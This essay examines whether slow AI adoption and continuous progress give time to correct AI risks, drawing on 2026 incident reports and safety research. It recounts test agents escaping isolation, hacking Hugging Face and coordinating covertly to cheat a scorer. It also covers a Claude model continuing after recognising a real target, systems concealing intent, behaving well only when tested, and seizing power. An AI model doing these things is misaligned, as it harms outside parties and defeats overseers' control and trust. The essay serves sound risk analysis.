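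The journalist Derek Thompson discusses the normal-technology view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labour market slowly, but is much more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological threats. Their reply, AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), doesn't rely on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue instead that society can build up its defences.

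The risk of misuse depends on when people can access advanced AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think publicly available systems are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms therefore gives defenders no extra time, and it may even do harm if the same institutions have to adopt the defences.

The risk of accidents with misaligned systems depends more on how much authority the systems have than on how many people use them. A chatbot that helps a million office workers write letters has little chance to do anything irreversible, but a single action by an agent with access to critical infrastructure might be irreversible. The most permissive organisation with such access therefore matters more than the average firm. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way towards this view. They admit in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view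 of loss of control incidents* (2026) that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their AI systems.

The adoption model can be extended to show how misleading an average might be. Suppose the economy as a whole takes W₁ = 20 years to adopt AI, with a hazard of h₁ = 0.02 a year at full adoption. A small group of bold adopters takes only W₂ = 2 years, and creates a hazard of h₂ = 0.1 a year because it lets AI systems act unchecked in dangerous places. These numbers are again invented. Hazards from separate sources add up, so if there are no safeguards until year L, and L is between 2 and 20,

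H = h₁L²/(2W₁) + h₂(L − W₂/2).

By year 10, the wider economy has contributed 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and the bold adopters have contributed 0.9. The chance of catastrophe is 61%, compared with 5% if the bold adopters didn't exist. If the wider economy took 80 years to adopt AI instead of 20, the chance would still be 60%. A survey of ordinary firms could find very slow adoption in either case, so we could learn almost nothing about the danger from it.

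The result depends on h₂, which nobody has measured. If the bold adopters use AI mainly for mundane work and h₂ is 0.002, they raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to only 7%, and the slow curve again matters most. The slow curve also matters most for harms that come from a whole society depending on AI, because those harms result from how widely AI is used. G2 is therefore well supported for broad economic change, but it fails for misuse. For accidents with powerful systems, whether it holds depends on what the least cautious organisations do.

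Adoption might not stay slow. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, again makes an exception for discontinuities such as recursive self-improvement. People may also remove the barriers to adoption on purpose. Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they have founded a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and find ways around some of them, for example by speeding up drug testing. They have good reasons, since delays in medicine lead to deaths. But if such reforms succeed across the economy, W will shrink, and safety plans based on slow adoption will have less time than expected.

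## Whether the danger waits for deployment

Slow adoption gives people extra time to address a danger only if that danger comes with adoption. The objection from gradual diffusion therefore depends most on G1, the premise that harm comes from deployment and not from development. Narayanan and Kapoor qualify this premise with the word "primarily".

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor support G1 by separating capability from power. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI as Normal Technology, they describe capability as a property of the system, while power depends on how people design the system's environment. They apply the distinction to Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Some of his criteria are capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, while others, such as ordering materials and directing experiments, require people's permission. An AI system that knew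 more medicine than any researcher still couldn't do a medical researcher's job unless someone allowed it to run large experiments on people.

On this view, loss of control has two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and systems with enough power escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to think very capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which would make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step instead. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they propose methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it while it runs, and making its actions reversible. They expect companies to want these controls because poorly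 controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

If they are right, a system that is still in the laboratory may be very capable but have almost no power, and G1 follows. But this assumes that people know how much access they have given the system. Computer networks have flaws that their owners don't know about, and a more capable system will find more of them. A system that is better at hacking therefore has more power in the same environment, even if nobody changes its permissions.

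Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree that limits on access are valuable while AI systems are close to human level, but doubt the limits would hold for much more capable systems. They compare the problem to espionage. A firm can protect itself from ordinary criminals with good passwords and spam filters, because few criminals will devote a government's resources to robbing it. Intelligence agencies have opponents who will, so they also work hard to make sure their own staff aren't enemy agents, and alignment is the equivalent precaution for AI. The comparison applies only if AI systems become far more capable than people who have AI tools of their own, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect.

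### AI that builds AI

A company can use an unreleased model for its own research as soon as the model is good enough. If that counts as deployment, G1 becomes more plausible but G2 fails, because adoption inside one company can take days. If deployment means only release to outsiders, G2 is more plausible, but G1 is true only if nothing that happens inside the company is dangerous. Neither definition makes both premises true of an AI laboratory.

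The AI Futures Project expects AI companies' internal use of their own models to drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems. These companies know how to use their models and face little regulation, so the usual reasons for slow diffusion hardly apply to them. A company that reached superintelligence could use it to remove barriers elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Slow diffusion in the rest of the economy wouldn't prevent this, and might not last long afterwards.

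Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI already does a significant part of AI research, and that other things limit progress: computing power is expensive, some capabilities may require data from the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans, whom they cite, analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A flood of AI-written research might therefore bring less progress than its volume suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues also expect a continuous curve without such a moment, but one that becomes very steep.

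A simple calculation shows how both descriptions could be true. Suppose AI takes over a share p of the time that research requires and does that part instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − p).

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

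| Share of research time that AI removes | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of research only doubles its speed, but going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times faster again. AI could therefore take over research at a steady pace for years, with most of the acceleration coming at the end. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would limit the share of research that AI can automate. If a fifth of research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, research can never become more than five times as fast. That would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but it would still allow five years of progress at the old pace to happen in one year. Nobody knows how large the remaining share is, or whether better methods would shrink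 it.

Most of the public figures on automation come from Anthropic's reports about itself. In September 2026 the company published an index showing that Claude, its family of models, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company was more restrained about the results in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said there that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, and that AI had made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

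As the table shows, automation can rise rapidly while speed increases only modestly. But the 26% can't be used as p, because work that Claude leads can still take time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. The index is good evidence that an AI company can hand over research to its own systems within months, but weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. A speed-up of less than two times fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations at least as well as their opponents'.

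### Models that the public never sees

Developers also do not release some of their most capable systems. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company had no plans to release it (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company that assessed only its released models would leave out the one most likely to have new dangerous abilities.

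Safeguards can also be weaker before release. The Next Web's article discusses filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but ran contractor chats without them for eleven months. This was a gap in protection against misuse, not a case of misalignment. But it counts somewhat against G1, since some people had access to the models without the protection Anthropic considered necessary for the public.

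### Harm during testing

An intelligence explosion is still a forecast, but AI systems have already harmed outsiders before deployment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest known case. In July 2026 the company was testing several models' hacking skills in environments meant to stay off the internet. AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

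The agents also attacked OpenAI itself, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a cluster of computers used for research. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. The agents were also trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain, so the attack did not improve their scores.

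METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They mainly studied July 7 to July 13, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that the redactions it hadn't flagged removed nothing important to its conclusions. The figures are therefore a good guide to the scale of the attack, although METR didn't check OpenAI's account of its response.

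OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious incident, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code that Claude published ran on 15 systems outside the test.

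Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a reliable rate for other tests. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and affected the same organisation. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, and Anthropic had told the models that there was no connection.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest model, which Anthropic was using for research, stopped after it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three isolated incidents were too few to be confident.

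In another case, testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Both companies slowed down afterwards. OpenAI isolated the model responsible and paused reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the OpenAI pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also halted all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review began. As it prepared to resume testing, it introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150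 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

### What the incidents mean for G1

G1 is false if read strictly, because a model caused harm during development. It broke into Hugging Face during testing, when it had no customers and wasn't doing any useful work, even inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's protections were also weakest during testing, because the company hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for released products. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, and found that these could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it wasn't running on these tests. Anthropic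 had also left off the safeguards it uses for released models, to measure what the models could do without them. In these cases, release would have made the models safer, whereas G1 suggests that danger rises when a system goes into service.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that people had given the models access in every case, and that ordinary precautions would have prevented the harm. This reply is strong for Anthropic's incidents, where someone had left the connection open and the models used only basic techniques. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The reply applies even better to the UK test.

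The claim that power depends on the access people grant fits the OpenAI incident less well. OpenAI had tried to withhold internet access, but the agents obtained it by finding flaws that the company didn't know about. If running flawed software counts as "granting" whatever access a system might gain through the flaws, the claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a reason to think people can withhold power when they want to. The distinction between capability and power is still useful for deciding what to protect, but it doesn't show that a highly capable system in a laboratory has little power.

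The damage was limited, and both developers changed their practices, but they were slow to notice the problem. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

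Anthropic took longer to detect its incidents. A letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar points out that the earliest went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. These may not be isolated cases, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

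These incidents show that there is some hazard before release, which slower adoption can't reduce. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, some refused to take part, and the group often undermined its own efforts, so the incidents don't establish that a system in testing could cause a catastrophe. The size of the hazard depends on how capable the next systems are and how well developers contain them.

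### The point of no return and economic growth

Even after deployment, the point of no return might come before economic growth speeds up. Kokotajlo gave several reasons for this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020). He pointed out that both events would be effects of AI capabilities. Each would require certain capabilities, and there would be a delay before those capabilities took effect. Unless the required capabilities and the delays are similar, there is no reason to expect the two events at the same time.

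The point of no return might come before AI speeds up the world economy, partly because of cost. To speed up the economy, AI would probably have to do a huge number of jobs more cheaply than people. But one very capable system could guide a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Political influence also may not require the factories and testing that new products need.

Kokotajlo also argues that a misaligned system might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, rather than defeat everyone who might oppose it. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, and once the people in charge agreed, the system could wait.

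His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans. World economic growth still seemed to be on its old path, and didn't accelerate much until around 1850. The people whom Europeans had conquered passed the point of no return long before economists could have seen it in the growth figures.

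The example is evidence against relying on growth statistics, but not against G1. Europeans had been sailing to the Americas for two centuries by 1700, so their ships were in heavy use long before growth accelerated. Kokotajlo himself advises against relying much on such analogies.

Most of his other scenarios also involve some deployment, because a politician has to take the system's advice or a government has to trust it. But a few users may be enough for the harm to occur, which weakens the argument that slow diffusion makes AI safe. People might still prevent the harm by refusing to use the system. He allows that the point of no return could be the day a system finishes training, but only if nobody can then contain it.

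Narayanan and Kapoor write on AI as Normal Technology that a marked change in GDP growth is a good proxy for fundamental change in the economy. Even if they are right, it may not be a good warning of lost control. A government that waited for growth to accelerate before taking the risk seriously would be assuming that the acceleration would come before any loss of control.

### What both camps accept

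In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. Its authors conceded that AI will broadly remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act independently and work together at least as well as top humans. They expect that until then, automating each part of research will leave a bottleneck somewhere else, and diffusion will remain fairly gradual.

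Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all", and their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory alone and would need a long cycle of feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace.

The two groups also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of G1, since a secret intelligence explosion would happen before the public had access to the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently accept that such an explosion would be dangerous and still think it unlikely. But their confidence that danger will come only after wide deployment then depends on a prediction that progress inside a laboratory will run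 out of useful feedback.

That prediction is least certain for AI research itself. An AI company can't learn internally how patients respond to a drug or how voters respond to a policy, but it can write code, train a model and measure the result. Computing power may still be scarce, and skill at AI research may not transfer to other work. Even so, the company already has much of the feedback it needs for AI research, the activity that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

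The essay's authors also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that current methods will leave AI systems misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. The two sides still disagree about how long this can work, because *AI 2027* predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

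For now, under both positions, developers need containment and monitoring in place before they begin training or testing a dangerous system. Outsiders may not know when that work begins, and both camps want AI companies to tell the public quickly about safety incidents and new capabilities, and to let independent auditors evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. Without that information, a government could closely track the spread of AI through the economy and still not know that a developer was already using a more capable system internally.

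## Whether continuous progress gives repeated chances to correct mistakes

AI systems can cause harm before their developers release them, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee time to correct mistakes. Continuous progress in capability might still provide that time. If each generation of systems is only slightly more capable than the last, developers could find and fix a fault before it becomes dangerous. This is premise G3, and it contradicts D3, which implies that nobody will be able to correct the mistakes that matter most.

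### What a slow takeoff is

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff differently, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year (*Takeoff speeds*, 2018). An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition, and most people living through it would find it extremely fast. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*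 argues that readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is a long way off. "Continuous" is a better word because it rules out jumps without implying anything about speed.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI system would still transform the world, with almost the same effect on economic growth and military power. So people would see what AI could do, and could experiment with different approaches to safety, before the most dangerous systems existed. But Christiano warned that this might happen within a few years, and that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

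His definition is also an imperfect test of continuity. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI-driven part starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Output could then double in one year without first doubling over four years, even though the technology had improved smoothly.

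### From continuity to learning by iteration

Early arguments about AI risk often imagined one system going from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable with little warning. Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued for measured scepticism about AI risk in *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, and later focused on this assumption of suddenness. He discussed it in an interview, to which *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* responds. He also wrote an analysis that distinguishes sudden emergence, where a very capable system appears without similar but weaker ones before it, from an explosive aftermath, where progress accelerates dramatically once the system exists.

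If advanced AI emerges gradually, weaker systems should show the same faults first, when people have both a reason and an opportunity to fix them. This is a good objection to anyone who simply assumes a sudden jump. It is weaker against someone who expects explosive progress after a gradual start, because people would get practice only with the systems that come before the explosion.

OpenAI plans to learn from each released system while the public adapts to it, but it expects that some future models may pose unacceptable risks even given their benefits. It might then test those models only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

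OpenAI's plan to learn from deployment applies only to systems that are safe enough to deploy. For the most dangerous systems, it would have to learn from controlled tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI believed it had isolated.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most exact version of the argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump as long as the inputs to AI progress (computing power, data and research effort) increase gradually. The assumption doesn't limit progress per month or year, because AI systems that automate research could increase the inputs very quickly. A huge improvement within a month could still count as continuous if it took a correspondingly huge amount of research.

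Shah and colleagues conclude from this assumption that developers can extrapolate current trends and prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. Developers don't, on this view, need safeguards that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system. They can also test their methods on each new generation of AI systems to find assumptions that fail only as capabilities improve.

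Shah and colleagues' method can tolerate sudden improvements if a system doesn't go from complete failure to reliable success at a task in one step, if the improvements are rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and if each affects a narrow skill rather than everything at once. A narrow improvement is less dangerous because the system's other weaknesses will probably still prevent it from completing complex plans.

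Shah and colleagues write, however, that developers can't wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, and must prepare before the evidence is clear. Iteration therefore means learning from tests and minor failures rather than from catastrophes. This is more cautious than expecting society to adjust to AI as accidents happen, and it requires minor failures to resemble severe ones closely enough to be useful.

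### Small steps with large effects

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI progress to be continuous but very steep. They compare exponential growth to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but skiing down is still dangerous. The comparison is fair, since continuity limits the size of each step but not how many steps AI takes in a year.

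Yudkowsky makes a different objection, that a small step can have a large effect. Replying to Christiano in 2021, he accepted that every very powerful system will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor's effects must be only slightly smaller. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but wasn't yet sustaining a chain reaction.

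His most important example is concealment. Suppose one system could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators, and a slightly better system could hide all of it. The weaker system would behave well because it would expect to be caught, while its successor could act against its operators without being caught. People who had studied the weaker system would have seen only good behavior, and they would be wrong to expect the same from its successor, even though the two systems could have nearly identical abilities and the same goals.

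Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI progress. Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, but humans have had far more influence on the world, which looks like a small step with a large effect. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas people will select AI systems for usefulness, so their usefulness should improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows how a small change in design can produce a much wider range of abilities.

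Christiano's explanation is plausible for the economic value of AI, which developers work hard to improve. But he also observed that features nobody is trying to improve often change rapidly, in both technology and evolution. Developers don't intentionally train systems to escape oversight, so by Christiano's reasoning, that ability could change suddenly as a side effect of steady progress in something else.

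A simple calculation shows another way smooth progress can have abrupt results. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system has the same chance p of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is p⁵⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
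| 99.9% | 95% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% per step makes the whole task more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Researchers have used similar reasoning to argue that many apparent jumps in AI ability are artefacts of measurement. Shah and colleagues cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and others, who found that most apparent jumps in a large set of tests came from scores that gave no credit for partly correct answers. With partial credit, progress looked smoother and was easier to predict.

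This is helpful for forecasting, but the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one for safety. A cyberattack that needs 50 successful steps doesn't help the attacker if it fails at step 40. Developers could see the danger coming if they measure each step, but might see almost nothing until late if they measure only completed attacks. Real systems can also detect errors and try again, which is not included in the calculation.

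### How smooth progress has been

Shah and colleagues support approximate continuity with evidence from other technologies and from AI. Katja Grace and others searched the historical record and found several inventions that advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of previous progress at once, but these were rare. In AI, David Owen found that forecasters could predict combined benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points when computing power increased tenfold. With an error that large, forecasters can't tell whether a system will be mediocre or very good, but a jump from total failure to mastery is unlikely.

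Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4's on a test that its designers had chosen because earlier models did badly on it. In both cases training computation had increased about tenfold or more, which is rare between one model and the next.

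More recent evidence also depends on the measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rises from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent trend at about 14 points a year. Progress sped up in 2024, but the index has risen at a fairly steady rate since, with no apparent jump.

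Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve, suggest much less gradual progress. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% at its release in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*), 30.16% in July (*Claude Opus 5*), and 62.7% in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At 14 points a year, the Capabilities Index would have risen by only about seven points over those six months.

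These results are compatible, because a broad index averages out abrupt gains on particular tests. They also roughly fit the conditions that Shah and colleagues set. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 was on one kind of task, and the July score was an intermediate stage between failure and success. But that stage lasted less than two months, which would be very little time to study a dangerous new ability.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day when the foundation tested the same model with different surrounding software, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information available to the model. This complicates learning by iteration, because a developer could test a system carefully, conclude that it lacked some ability, and be wrong as soon as someone wrote better software for it, even without a new generation of models.

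### Whether each step lasts long enough

Even if failures carry over perfectly from one generation to the next, developers need time to understand them and find a solution. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

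If the horizon doubles every d months and research on a problem takes T months, the horizon grows during the research by a factor of

2^(T/d).

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year project and 64-fold during a two-year project. If systems can do 16 hours of work when a two-year project starts, they can do about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, when it ends. Over the four years that OpenAI originally allowed for solving alignment, the horizon would double twelve times, growing by a factor of 4,096. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would still grow about 13-fold in two years.

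These are extrapolations, not forecasts. METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks, and a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But the extrapolations show that research moving at an ordinary pace can fall several generations behind. Some corrections are much quicker, since a developer can retrain a model or tighten its permissions within weeks. G3 is therefore more plausible for faults with known solutions than for faults that need a new scientific idea.

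AI might also speed up safety research, and Shah and colleagues expect it to take over much of that work. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* suggests measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work people can do between human-level and strongly superhuman AI, instead of by calendar time. An improvement that is sudden in calendar time might then look gradual relative to the analysis done to prepare for it.

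This works only if safety research accelerates about as much as capability research. Suppose AI makes capability research five times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, because people have to check the safety results themselves. Each doubling of capability would then come with 40% as much safety work as before. People also have to trust the AI systems that do the research, which is difficult if the research is meant to find out whether such systems are trustworthy.

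### First critical tries

The strongest reason to doubt that continuous progress gives repeated chances to correct mistakes is Yudkowsky's "first critical try" argument, which says that feedback can't help after a failure that nobody survives. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, similarly argues that most theories don't work the first time anyone really tries them.

Joe Carlsmith's essay on first critical tries defines the dangerous point in terms of a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the phrase "first critical try" can make the problem sound stranger than it is. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because you couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at very difficult things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in safer conditions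 that are similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the central question is whether developers can learn enough about AI systems' motives while the stakes are low.

He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single agent |
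| Coordination | Several agents act together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short time | Limit how much damage they could do before people can respond |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before others follow |

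Carlsmith thinks people might be able to avoid a unilateral advantage altogether, and should try to. This would require power to remain widely distributed and defensive technology to keep improving. Continuous progress helps, because a new system would have to compete with many others that were almost as capable. A very fast intelligence explosion inside one company would make a unilateral advantage much harder to avoid.

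The same defence creates a risk that AI systems will coordinate with each other. If only AI systems are good enough to detect an AI hacker or supervise a superhuman assistant, people depend on them not to join the systems they are supposed to restrain. Carlsmith thinks this situation is likely if development continues unabated. People could try to stop the systems from communicating, but he doubts this would work for highly superintelligent agents. The summer's incidents suggest it may be difficult even with weaker ones, since agents in OpenAI's test shared their work on an unauthorised channel.

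Blocking communication between AI systems wouldn't prevent correlated failures. A war or natural disaster might give many systems an opportunity to seek power at the same time, and one visible attempt might prompt others. Carlsmith therefore considers a short-term correlation advantage even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage.

Continuous progress helps most with failures that happen one at a time, and less when many copies of a model, or many models trained in similar ways, have the same fault. Millions of safe interactions with copies of one model are also much weaker evidence than they appear, because they all test the same design.

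### A last try after many

Defenders of G3 could reply that "first critical try" is a misleading name, because developers will have trained, tested and corrected a long series of slightly weaker systems before any system can disempower humanity. The critical try would follow many earlier ones, much as the Moon landing followed a series of test flights.

Gradual progress can give developers relevant experience. But an AI system may behave differently in a rehearsal if it can tell that it is in one, whereas gravity works the same way in a rehearsal as in a real landing. The value of earlier attempts depends on whether misaligned systems reveal their misalignment before they are likely to succeed in acting on it.

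Carlsmith notes that a decisive strategic advantage may not arrive at a definite point, because each successive system may simply be more likely than the last to succeed if it tries to take over. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attempt by the first generation has a 0.1% chance of success, and this chance doubles with each generation. Every generation makes one attempt, and people solve the problem after a certain number of attempts fail. In an alternative case, systems make no attempt until the chance of success is above 10%, which first happens in the eighth generation.

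| Failed attempts needed to solve the problem | Chance of takeover if systems try from the start | Chance of takeover if systems wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 68% |

Capabilities grow equally smoothly whether systems attempt takeover early or wait, and people learn equally well from failure. If people needed to see three failures, takeover would be very unlikely when systems tried early but probable when they waited. Even with early attempts, the chance of takeover would be about 12% if people needed to see seven failures and 72% if they needed to see ten.

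Today's systems seem closer to the better case, in which failures come early and are easy to detect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were clumsy, left extensive records and gained nothing, though they were trying to cheat on a test, not take over. A misaligned system might also have a reason to act early if it expected its developers to retrain or replace it. But patience and strategic judgment are capabilities too, and they could improve with the rest, so evidence that current systems fail openly doesn't establish that later ones will.

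### Tests that models can recognise

If models behave well only when they think they are being tested, good test results will mislead developers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, worked with OpenAI to see whether training could reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. They taught models to consider explicit rules against such behavior before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike the training.

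Apollo Research and OpenAI found a fault, changed the training and reduced the fault by a factor of about 30, but some of this apparent correction may have come from models recognising tests more often, rather than from better behavior in general. The researchers couldn't rule this out because the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests. The models also took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware.

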